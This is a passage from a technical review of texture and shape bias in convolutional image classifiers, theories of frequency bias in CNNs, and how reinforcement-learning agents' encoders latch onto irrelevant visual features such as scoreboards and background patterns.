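Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the parts of ordinary training that produce the preference for texture and found that random cropping was one. Programs that train classifiers usually cut a random rectangle out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and resize it to the network's input size. A crop of a dog may therefore show its fur but not its outline. Training on central crops instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from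 19.5 to 28.4 per cent and that of AlexNet from 28.2 to 37.5 per cent.

They then returned to random crops and altered half of the training pictures. Gaussian blur raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.2 per cent, colour distortion to 25.8 per cent and random noise to 30.7 per cent. Combining all three with larger crops, more frequent alterations and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Blur and noise both make fine detail less reliable, so their effect fits the high-frequency explanation. But colour distortion raised shape bias as much as blur did, even though it leaves most fine detail in place.

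The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 first trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, with only its final layers then trained on labels, had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels throughout. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar features for differently altered copies of an image, gave 37.0 per cent. Labelled training with the same alterations gave 40.4 per cent, so SimCLR's advantage over ordinary labelled training probably came from the alterations. Convolution seemed to matter very little. A network that replaced convolution with attention, which combines nearby positions according to their content, had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for its convolutional counterpart.

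Hermann and colleagues also showed that a texture-biased network still contains information about shape. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape in 66 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 81 per cent, where guessing would give about 6 per cent. A low shape score on the cue-conflict test therefore doesn't mean that the network's features lack shape information. A reinforcement learning agent that reuses such an encoder trains its own output layers, so it could use the shape information that the original classifier neglected.

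### Objections to the test

The cue-conflict test became the standard measure of texture bias, but Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to it.

Critics of the cue-conflict test object that style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour as well as texture. A network that labels a boat with a "chair" texture as a chair may therefore be responding to recognisable parts of chairs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found some support for this. Across many networks, accuracy on the transferred textures correlated, class by class, with accuracy on pure shapes, which would not be expected if the textures contained no shape.

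They also object that style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object. Texture then appears at many more positions than shape, and a convolutional network pools evidence across positions. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) had already tested this by fading the background to white. It measured whether a network's features for one image were closer to those for an image with the same shape or for one with the same texture. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the share of shape matches rose from 2 per cent to slightly more than half, and every other network tested also ended up favouring shape. However, networks with random weights favoured shape too, so some of the effect may come from outlines that overlap pixel for pixel. The preference survived when the researchers moved the objects to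 random positions. Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar control, with silhouettes cut out of texture pictures, and found that the texture bias weakened but did not reverse.

The remaining objection is that the human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. Some people tried to name the textures and failed, but that doesn't rule out the objection, because they were probably looking at the same icons.

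Burgert and colleagues also argue more broadly that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. When two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, but this is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall on ordinary photographs without that cue. The shape bias score can also hide poor overall performance. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. This matters in practice because the test normally considers only a few labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet-trained convolutional networks to choose any label, the networks identified just 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures in the cue-conflict images.

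### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler measurement. They weakened one kind of feature in a photograph, left the others as intact as they could, and recorded what fraction of its original accuracy a network kept. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and four alterations:

- To suppress global shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts whole.
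- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which mostly preserves boundaries.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

They checked the alterations with two measures of texture (brightness variation within small windows, and the share of energy at high frequencies) and two measures of how well edges matched the original. The bilateral filter reduced the texture measures to 55 and 49 per cent, and the edge measures to 74 and 86 per cent. Shuffling the cells of a 6×6 grid left both texture measures at 100 per cent and reduced the edge measures to 21 and 15 per cent. Gaussian blur, box blur and a median filter removed more texture than the bilateral filter but damaged edges more overall.

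Twenty people took the same test. To avoid the problem with icons, they chose from category names in alphabetical order, and they could also answer "not clear". The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
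| ResNet50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three-quarters without local shape. Losing local shape also reduced people's accuracy the most, but by much less. With modern training, which alters the training pictures in more varied ways, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy without local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may be specific to the test, because modern training often blanks out or swaps rectangles of a picture and so gives a network practice with broken images.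 EfficientNet also had modern training but kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy without local shape.

The figure of 80 per cent for texture probably overstates the network's performance. Most of the 800 photographs were those a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and the task had only 16 broad categories. When Burgert and colleagues ran the analysis on all thousand ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88 per cent of classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, stone walls and spiders' webs.

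Shuffling also creates straight seams where pieces meet. To measure their effect, the group copied only the seams, as lines two pixels wide, onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8×8 grid, the ordinary ResNet50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7 per cent after full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91 and 35 per cent. The lines interrupt some of the object's edges but leave nearly all of the picture in place, so almost half of the ordinary network's loss may have come from the seams rather than from the loss of shape. The 28 per cent figure is therefore an imperfect measure of reliance on local shape, at least for older networks.

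The features that networks relied on also varied with the type of image. Networks trained on natural photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, which is often diagnostic in skin and tissue samples, although individual datasets varied a lot. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost the most performance when the group suppressed texture, presumably because fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no characteristic outline. All of these networks were ResNet50s, so the same architecture can rely mainly on shape, colour or texture depending on what it learns to classify.

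### Replies from 2026

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) objects to Burgert and colleagues' comparison because shuffling and filtering have no common scale of strength. If shuffling destroys more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog than filtering does, a network that relies equally on shape and texture will lose more accuracy to shuffling. The paper offers a way to match the strength of the two.

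They describe every picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute how well the categories separate:

J = (scatter between category averages) / (scatter within categories).

Jiang and colleagues then defined the damage done by an alteration as 1 − J(altered)/J(original). If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, to suppress shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks were less accurate under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

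The point about unequal damage is valid for the gap between 80 and 28 per cent. But Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations, and Gaussian blur isolates texture less well than the bilateral filter does. When Burgert and colleagues checked a Gaussian blur with the same settings as Jiang and colleagues' main example, it preserved 66 per cent on the combined edge measure, compared with 80 per cent for the bilateral filter. A network that relied on crisp local shape would also do worse under this blur. Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage scale to the same 800 pictures on which they computed J, using up to 512 components, which probably exaggerates how well the original categories separate. They limit their conclusion to these alterations, networks, pictures and features.

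Kim and colleagues, who criticised the cue-conflict test, built a replacement that presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. The network's score on each picture is one divided by the rank of the correct label among its guesses, so a correct label ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

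They present this as agreement with Burgert and colleagues, though they also fault that group for not fully accounting for low-level texture. The score is so close to one half partly because they picked classes and pictures that made the two cues about equally recognisable. Still, the result shows that the strong preference found in 2018 depends on the test images. It remains unclear whether an ordinary convolutional network relies somewhat more on texture or on local shape in everyday photographs, and the answer so far changes with the method of suppression.

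### Texture, edges and high frequencies

These experiments don't show whether networks depend on high spatial frequencies. The bilateral filter reduced the ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by only a fifth, but it left about half of the high-frequency share of the energy in place, and it preserves sharp edges best. Burgert and colleagues also set a low threshold for "high", counting everything beyond 11 cycles across a picture that can hold 112. The network might therefore have relied heavily on fine detail, in the form of sharp edges, and still appeared free of texture bias.

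The drop to 28 per cent isn't evidence of a high-frequency bias either. Shuffling leaves the fine detail inside each piece untouched and adds more at the seams. The measure of high-frequency energy could not reflect this addition because its formula caps the score at 100 per cent. Shuffling does destroy the arrangement of the pieces. The network performed fairly well with pieces 75 pixels wide and badly with pieces 37 pixels wide, so it seems to need arrangements of edges that extend over dozens of pixels, some of which would survive a moderate blur.

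The Gaussian blur in the reply by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to a frequency test. In their main example, it halves the strength of a wave with 21 cycles across the picture and removes about 99 per cent of a wave with 56 cycles. Their five convolutional networks kept 68 per cent of their accuracy on average, and five transformers kept 84 per cent. Whatever this difference implies about texture and shape, it suggests that the convolutional networks depended more on fine detail than the transformers did. As in other filtering experiments, part of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because the filtered images were unfamiliar. The two groups also differed in training, so convolution may not be the cause of the difference.

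The stylised training experiments of Geirhos and colleagues give the clearest sign that a network's shape bias is separate from the frequencies it relies on. Their ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures had a far stronger shape bias than the ordinary one, and it coped better with almost every distortion they tried except blur. Under defocus blur, its score on a standard error scale was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. The group suggested that paintings contain an excess of high frequencies and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together lowered the error score to 69.6, so the weakness is avoidable. But someone who chose an agent's encoder for its high shape bias, hoping to reduce its dependence on fine detail, could increase that dependence instead.

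A network can also become less sensitive to high frequencies without losing its preference for texture. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks much less sensitive to high-frequency waves. This training appears to raise shape bias on the cue-conflict test, but on the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, twelve adversarially trained networks showed no significant change in their preference between shape and texture. Reliance on texture also doesn't have to involve high frequencies, since broad stripes are a texture too.

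The comparison with people offers better support for a high-frequency bias than the texture experiments do. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes tests of 52 networks from 2021 or earlier. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came near human accuracy on distorted images overall, and two surpassed it, but none came close to people on low-pass (blurred) images. All of them were also more texture-biased than people on the cue-conflict test, though some newer ones were less so. In an earlier experiment described in the review, networks outperformed people on a distortion once their training included it, but that training helped little with other distortions. The gap on blurred images may therefore come more from the rarity of blur in these networks' training images than from anything built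 into convolution.

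## Theory of why convolutional networks might favour some frequencies

In the experiments on classifiers, the frequencies that a network relied on changed with the dataset. A theory could separate the effect of convolution from the effect of the images, and only the effect of convolution would carry over to an agent with quite different images. The best-known theoretical result is spectral bias. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found the same order in convolutional classifiers. Both results are compatible with a bias towards high spatial frequencies, because they concern how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, rather than how quickly pixel values change across an image.

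### Function frequency and spatial frequency

In their main experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network on single numbers between 0 and 1 rather than on images. For each number, the network had to output the value of a sum of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles over that range and the fastest with 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

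A formal definition appears in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022). Write the network's remaining error after ℓ training steps as a sum of waves,

f_ℓ − f* = Σ α_i φ_i,

where f_ℓ is the network's current function, f* is the one that fits the training data best, and the φ_i are waves in order of rising frequency. Spectral bias means that α_i shrinks faster for lower i.

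Rahaman and colleagues traced the slower learning of high frequencies to the network's ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and these functions have weak high-frequency components. Training changes the component at frequency k at a rate that falls at least as fast as 1/k. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to a wider range of networks. The argument still appears as standard material in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026).

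For an image classifier, these waves run through the space of all possible images, not across a single picture. In Xu and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, the classifier is a function of 784 pixel brightness values. Its function frequency in one of those values is how quickly the output changes as that pixel gets brighter.

The alternating row of eight pixels, 110, 90, 110, 90 and so on, shows how the two come apart. Suppose a network outputs the strength of the alternation,

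F(4) = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ − x₆ + x₇ − x₈)/8.

This output depends only on the highest spatial frequency in the row, but it is a linear function of the pixel values. If the alternation strengthens from 10 to 11, the output also rises from 10 to 11. Spectral bias makes a function like this easy to learn. Now suppose a network has to output 1 when the row's average brightness rounds to an even number and 0 when it rounds to an odd one. That output depends only on zero spatial frequency, but it flips every time the average rises by one unit, so spectral bias makes it hard to learn.

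*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) describes networks as learning both kinds of frequency from low to high. This order is common for spatial frequency but not universal. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues created artificial images from which a network learned the highest frequency band first.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured function frequency in ordinary image classifiers. They altered the training labels by an amount that oscillated across image space and checked whether networks learned this false pattern. Networks learned slow oscillations almost at once but did not learn the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data. Along straight paths between test images, the more accurate networks changed their output more slowly between two images of the same class but more sharply between images of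 different classes, so lower function frequency was not always better.

In another test, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made the labels oscillate with the strength of a single wave in the picture. They kept the function frequency fixed and varied only the wave's spatial frequency. The network learned the false pattern most readily when the spatial frequency was low but nonzero. The researchers listed several possible causes, including the statistics of photographs and the convolutional architecture, but left the question open.

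Convolution favours low spatial frequencies when a network produces an image. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, trained convolutional networks to turn fixed random noise into a single picture, and the broad areas appeared before the detail. In a one-dimensional version, the network fitted a wave with 5 cycles after 45 steps and one with 50 cycles after 151. A version with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every input, learned both at the same speed. Very wide convolutional networks, with 1,280 channels per layer, generally learned the higher-frequency wave first. These results apply to networks that output images, such as those some agents use to reconstruct their observations. Encoders take images as input, so any frequency bias in them requires a different explanation.

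### Full-width kernels favour few frequencies

Most such theories start from *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which studies networks without ReLU units. The output of such a linear network is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = Σ β_i x_i, however many layers it has. Extra layers do not let the network compute more functions, but they affect which function gradient descent finds. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

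The networks had L − 1 convolutional layers, with kernels as wide as the input, and one fully connected layer at the end. They had to separate two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, that some weighted sum of pixels could separate perfectly. Write β̂(k) for the Fourier transform of the weights β. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that the direction of β approaches a solution of

minimise (Σ |β̂(k)|^(2/L))^(L/2), subject to y_n f(x_n) ≥ 1 for every training image n.

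The exponent 2/L follows in four steps:

1. A convolution multiplies each wave by a factor, so the layers' factors multiply: β̂(k) = ŵ₁(k) · ŵ₂(k) · … · ŵ_L(k).
2. Among the weights that separate the classes by a given margin, gradient descent leads toward those with a small sum of squares.
3. The cheapest way to make a product of size b from L factors is to give each factor the size b^(1/L), which costs L · b^(2/L).
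4. Adding this cost over all frequencies gives L Σ |β̂(k)|^(2/L), which is smallest exactly where the expression above is smallest.

Suppose that two frequencies separate the classes equally well. The network can use one at strength 1 or both at strength ½, and it favours the option with the smaller sum of squared weights across all layers. With one layer, this sum is 1 for one frequency and 2 × ¼ = ½ for both, so the network favours using both. With two layers, the sum is 2 for either option. With four layers, it is 4 for one frequency and 4 × 2 × √½ ≈ 5.7 for both, so the network favours using one. Deeper convolutional networks therefore concentrate their weight on fewer frequencies. In fully connected linear networks, depth made no difference, and the solution was always the one with the smallest sum of squared β_i.

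Swapping the high and low frequencies would not change the formula's value, so the theorem predicts a preference for few frequencies but not for high ones. Which frequencies the network prefers depends on the images. If two classes differ by 10 units at a low frequency and by 1 unit at a high one, the network needs a weight of 0.1 to separate them using the low frequency and a weight of 1 using the high one. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the theorem suggests, if anything, a low-frequency bias.

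The proof assumes that training drives the error to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change reduces the quantity being minimised, and not necessarily its minimum. The preference for few frequencies still seems to hold in networks with ReLU units. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) hid a faint signal in CIFAR-10 by altering about a tenth of the frequency components, with a different random pattern for each class. Accuracy rose from 52 to 87 per cent in a full-width convolutional network, but only from 49 to 55 per cent in a fully connected one.

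### Narrow kernels spread across frequencies

Real convolutional networks have kernels only a few pixels wide, and Gunasekar and colleagues noted that this could change the bias. Ortega Caro and colleagues argued that small kernels push networks toward high frequencies. They relied on the uncertainty principle, the theorem in Fourier analysis that a signal confined to a few positions cannot also be confined to a few frequencies.

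A symmetric three-pixel kernel (a, b, a) multiplies a wave of frequency ω by b + 2a cos ω. With only two numbers to choose, it can't pick out one frequency and block all the others. For a row of eight pixels, the table compares the blur that Fleet and Jepson analysed with an edge kernel and with a kernel as wide as the row:

| Cycles across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring kernel (¼, ½, ¼) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
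| Edge kernel (−¼, ½, −¼) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Average of all eight pixels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow blurring kernel lets through some high frequencies that the full-width average removes, which is the effect Ortega Caro and colleagues describe. But the edge kernel also lets through low frequencies that a full-width kernel could have removed. The uncertainty principle forces both kernels to spread across frequencies, and it does not favour high frequencies over low ones.

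The paper's proof does not solve this problem. Its first step gives a minimum for the share of a narrow kernel's energy that lies outside a chosen band. Ortega Caro and colleagues chose a low band, which gives a minimum for the high frequencies, but choosing a high band would equally give a minimum for the low ones. The second step, which extends the result to several layers, relies on the claim that the low-frequency share of the whole stack is at most the product of the layers' shares. This is false, because stacking a kernel strengthens its existing bias, whether towards low or high frequencies. For example, the blurring kernel has 82 per cent of its energy at 0 or 1 cycles, so the claim implies that two such layers have at most 67 per cent there (0.82 × 0.82). They actually have 94 per cent, because the second blur removes most of the high frequencies left by the first.

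The experiments in the paper are more convincing than the proof. In one, Ortega Caro and colleagues hid class-specific signals in a single frequency band of CIFAR-10, and made them weaker in the higher bands, where photographs have less energy. These are the accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers, which reached only about 35 to 41 per cent without a hidden signal:

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
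|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow kernels (ordinary convolution) | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Full-width kernels | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Narrow kernels, different weights at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |

Only the ordinary convolutional network made much use of the medium and high signals, so architecture matters a great deal, at least for faint regular patterns. But that network used the medium signal almost as well as the high one, which fits a sensitivity spread across frequencies better than a bias toward the highest ones. Every network scored perfectly with the low-frequency signal, so the test can't show whether any of them were biased toward high frequencies over low ones.

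The third row shows that narrow kernels alone are not enough. The kernels there were just as narrow, but the network could use different weights at each position, and it found much less of the signal.

Ortega Caro and colleagues also varied the kernel width of linear networks from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10. With narrower kernels, the trained weights had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. A possible explanation, which doesn't depend on the disputed theorem, is that full-width networks trained on photographs concentrate their weights' energy on a few low frequencies, while narrow kernels force it to spread into higher ones. This would also explain why the architecture made no difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that has no useful high-frequency content.

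Further evidence comes from adversarial perturbations, small changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs* (Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) varied only the width of the first layer's kernels in a 34-layer ResNet, from 3 to 11 pixels. With wider kernels, the perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies and had to be larger to succeed, while accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. This study shares two authors with the earlier one, so its support is not fully independent. Its other test is less favourable to the idea of a high-frequency bias, because when Liang and colleagues amplified one frequency band at a time, all of the networks lost more accuracy from changes at low to middle frequencies than from changes at middle to high ones.

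Networks without ordinary convolution layers showed a similar pattern. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that perturbations for transformers had more low-frequency energy than perturbations for a convolutional network of about the same accuracy. But perturbations are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, since in the group's own networks their spectrum correlated only weakly or moderately with the spectrum of the weights (0.24 to 0.50).

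### The statistics of the training images

In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) proposed a rival account in which the images matter most. They asked why networks' sensitivity to different frequencies varies so much between datasets. A function's representation cost is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given network can compute it. For a linear convolutional network with full-width kernels, one channel and one output, this is L Σ |β̂(k)|^(2/L), the same expression that follows from the work of Gunasekar and colleagues. Here it comes from weight decay, a common training penalty equal to λ times the sum of squared weights, so the result doesn't depend on a particular measure of error.

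With one layer and squared error, the solution is simple enough to write down. Let τ(k) be the variance of frequency k across the training images, and β̂₀(k) the weight that the network would learn without weight decay. If different frequencies vary independently, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10, then

β̂(k) = β̂₀(k) · τ(k)/(τ(k) + λ).

Weight decay barely reduces a network's sensitivity to frequencies that vary a lot, but almost eliminates its sensitivity to those that vary little. High frequencies vary little in photographs, so Godfrey and colleagues concluded that networks trained on photographs should be most sensitive to low frequencies.

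That conclusion relies on β̂₀ being roughly equal at all frequencies, but β̂₀ also depends on the labels. Suppose a low frequency has a variance of 100, a high one has a variance of 1, and both correlate equally well with the label. Without weight decay, the high frequency gets ten times the weight, because its values are ten times smaller. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the low frequency's weight by 0.99 and the high frequency's by 0.5. The high frequency still has five times the weight, so the network is more sensitive to a change of fixed size at that frequency, but the high frequency contributes only half as much to the output as the low one. With λ = 100, the high frequency has a fifth of the low frequency's weight and contributes 2 per cent as much. A network can therefore be more sensitive to high frequencies while relying more on low ones, which may explain some of the conflicting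 results from filtering and added waves.

From the theory, Godfrey and colleagues predicted that a network's sensitivity would follow the frequencies in its training images, and would follow them more closely in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, on ten classes of ImageNet, and on copies of both with the lowest frequencies removed. They measured how much each network's output responded to a tiny change at each frequency.

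The first prediction mostly held. Networks trained on ordinary photographs were generally less sensitive at higher frequencies, and removing low frequencies from the training images clearly changed the pattern. But the networks remained sensitive to the very lowest frequencies even when their training images contained none. In most of the nonlinear networks this sensitivity grew during training, so it was not just left over from the random starting weights. Godfrey and colleagues suspected that the causes were ReLU units, small kernels and pooling, which merges neighbouring positions. Small kernels can't be the only cause, since networks with full-width kernels showed the same effect.

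The predictions about depth and weight decay held for networks that matched the theory except for their ReLU units. The weight decay prediction also held for a small network with narrow kernels. The effect of depth was unclear for the VGG family. Both predictions failed for ResNets, which showed no visible trend with depth, and in which stronger weight decay seemed to shift sensitivity toward high frequencies.

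Changing the training objective reversed the pattern. Godfrey and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images with a contrastive objective, which rewards similar features for related images and an even spread of features across all images. The images varied mostly at low frequencies, but the networks were most sensitive to high ones. This is probably because a few strong low frequencies would otherwise dominate the features, so the network has to amplify the weak high ones to spread the features evenly.

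The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each leaves out a factor central to the other. Representation cost theory assumes full-width kernels, so it can't rule out an effect of narrow ones. The uncertainty argument compares kernels without considering the training images. Abello and colleagues' finding that architecture mattered little doesn't settle the dispute, because all three architecture families they compared rely mainly on small shared kernels. On present evidence, kernel width affects how wide a range of frequencies a network can use, and the images, labels and training objective determine which of those frequencies it uses.

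### Why the theorems do not cover an agent's encoder

An agent's encoder breaks most of the assumptions behind these results. It has ReLU units, and its layers usually skip positions. This causes aliasing, which mixes frequencies, so the network no longer handles each one separately. Both theories depend on the product formula for β̂(k), which then fails.

Gunasekar and colleagues also assumed fixed labels and a training error that falls to zero. In temporal-difference learning, the target moves as the network learns, and the network predicts a number instead of a class. Gunasekar and colleagues warned that biases of this kind can be much more fragile under squared error. Architecture probably still has some effect. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), convolutional and fully connected linear networks that started from the same function took different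 paths on a regression task as well as on classification, although those targets were also fixed.

The data account is also hard to apply to agents. An agent's actions determine which images it receives, so the variances τ(k) change as its behaviour improves. Game screens may not resemble photographs, and some, like the one with the one-pixel ball and the patterned wall, may have much of their variation at high frequencies. An agent trained without weight decay lacks the penalty that the theory assumes. Some agents' encoders also train with a contrastive objective, and the results of Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity of such an encoder could rise with frequency even on images dominated by broad areas.

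Agents' encoders have narrow kernels with shared weights, like the networks that found the hidden signals in CIFAR-10. A wall pattern that happens to accompany high reward is a similar signal, so a convolutional encoder could probably detect it. However, the hidden signals predicted the correct label in every image from the first training step, while an agent has to discover which screens lead to reward. Spectral bias raises a different problem for agents, because a value estimate may have to change sharply between two screens that look almost the same.

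## Constructed environments that show how agents learn irrelevant features

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, a character runs from left to right through a level while a scoreboard and timer change in the corner of the screen. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game and rewarded them for moving right. The paper's saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as clouds and textures in the background.

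Because a saliency map shows sensitivity rather than reliance, the group also changed what the agents could see. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000, where the group stopped training. Hiding the scoreboard behind a black rectangle during training improved results on 11 new levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. Rewards on the new levels still stayed far below 5,000, which suggests that the scoreboard caused only a small part of the gap between training and new levels. The comparison is rough because test episodes began at various points in the levels.

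The timer is useful in training because the game is deterministic. If the agent repeats the same actions, it is always at the same place in the level when the timer shows a given value. Clouds and background textures slide backward as the character moves forward, so their positions also indicate progress. These cues don't help on a level with a different layout.

### Levels that differ only in appearance

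To study the problem without the complications of a real game, Song and colleagues wrote the observation in state s of level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f is the same on every level and encodes the information the agent needs, such as the positions of the character and its enemies. The function g_θ changes from level to level and encodes features such as scenery. A third function, h, combines their outputs into one observation. All levels share the same dynamics and rewards. The generalisation gap is the average reward on the training levels minus the average over all possible levels.

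Both functions depend on the state. Within one level, the scenery may reveal the state completely, but the next level encodes it differently.

The group first tried this on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost grows with the square of both. By default, 100 inputs carried the state in the same form on every level, and 1,000 carried it in a form that varied between levels. On a single training level, a policy could reach the minimum cost using either group of inputs or a mixture. Only a policy that ignored the varying inputs would do as well on other levels, and gradient descent did not produce one. The gap between performance on the training level and on other levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of varying inputs. Extra or wider linear layers reduced the gap,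 although they did not let the policy compute anything new.

After training on ten levels, neural network agents improved on new levels in some simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, but not in others.

To test convolutional networks, the group turned the state into an 84×84-pixel image, half of it generated by f and half by g_θ. NatureCNN generalised worst, IMPALA better and a larger version of IMPALA best, the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. In another test, the networks received only the irrelevant half, generated by g_θ, so an agent could succeed only by memorising each level. When the underlying task was linear control, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5. The larger IMPALA could not memorise even 2, although it had the most weights. All three networks are convolutional, so convolution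 alone does not determine how readily an agent learns irrelevant features.

Networks also varied widely in how well they generalized on CoinRun itself. After training on 100 levels, 15 convolutional networks, most of them designed for photographs, earned average rewards of 9 or 10 on those levels but only 3 to 6.5 on new ones. CoinRun's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so observational overfitting may account for only some of the drop in reward.

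### Two features that predict reward equally well

A small example shows why training does not remove the irrelevant part. In the game with the ball and the patterned wall, suppose a network has to predict whether a screen is better than average (+1) or worse (−1). The ball's signal is +1 on good screens and −1 on bad ones. During training, the wall's pattern happens to change at the same moments. Its signal is three times as large, +3 or −3, because the wall covers more pixels. The network's estimate is

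V = w_ball × (ball signal) + w_wall × (wall signal),

so the squared error on every training screen is (w_ball + 3w_wall − 1)². Any pair of weights with w_ball + 3w_wall = 1 makes it zero:

| w_ball | w_wall | Estimate for a good screen in training | Estimate for a good screen with the wall's signal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | ⅓ | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 |

Every row has the same training error, but gradient descent from zero weights leads to the last. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its signal, so the wall's weight always moves three times as far as the ball's. With a step size of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15), then to (0.075, 0.225), and approach (0.1, 0.3). The wall then contributes 0.9 of the estimate and the ball 0.1, a ninefold difference, because the wall's signal and weight are each three times as large as the ball's.

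The starting weights matter too. A network that began at (0, ⅓) would have no error and would never change. Song and colleagues proved a related result for a one-step version of their linear control task, with n state values, p varying inputs and m training levels whose encodings do not overlap. If the weights start at zero, their formula for the expected cost on new levels simplifies to

n(1 + nm/p) / (2(m + 1)²).

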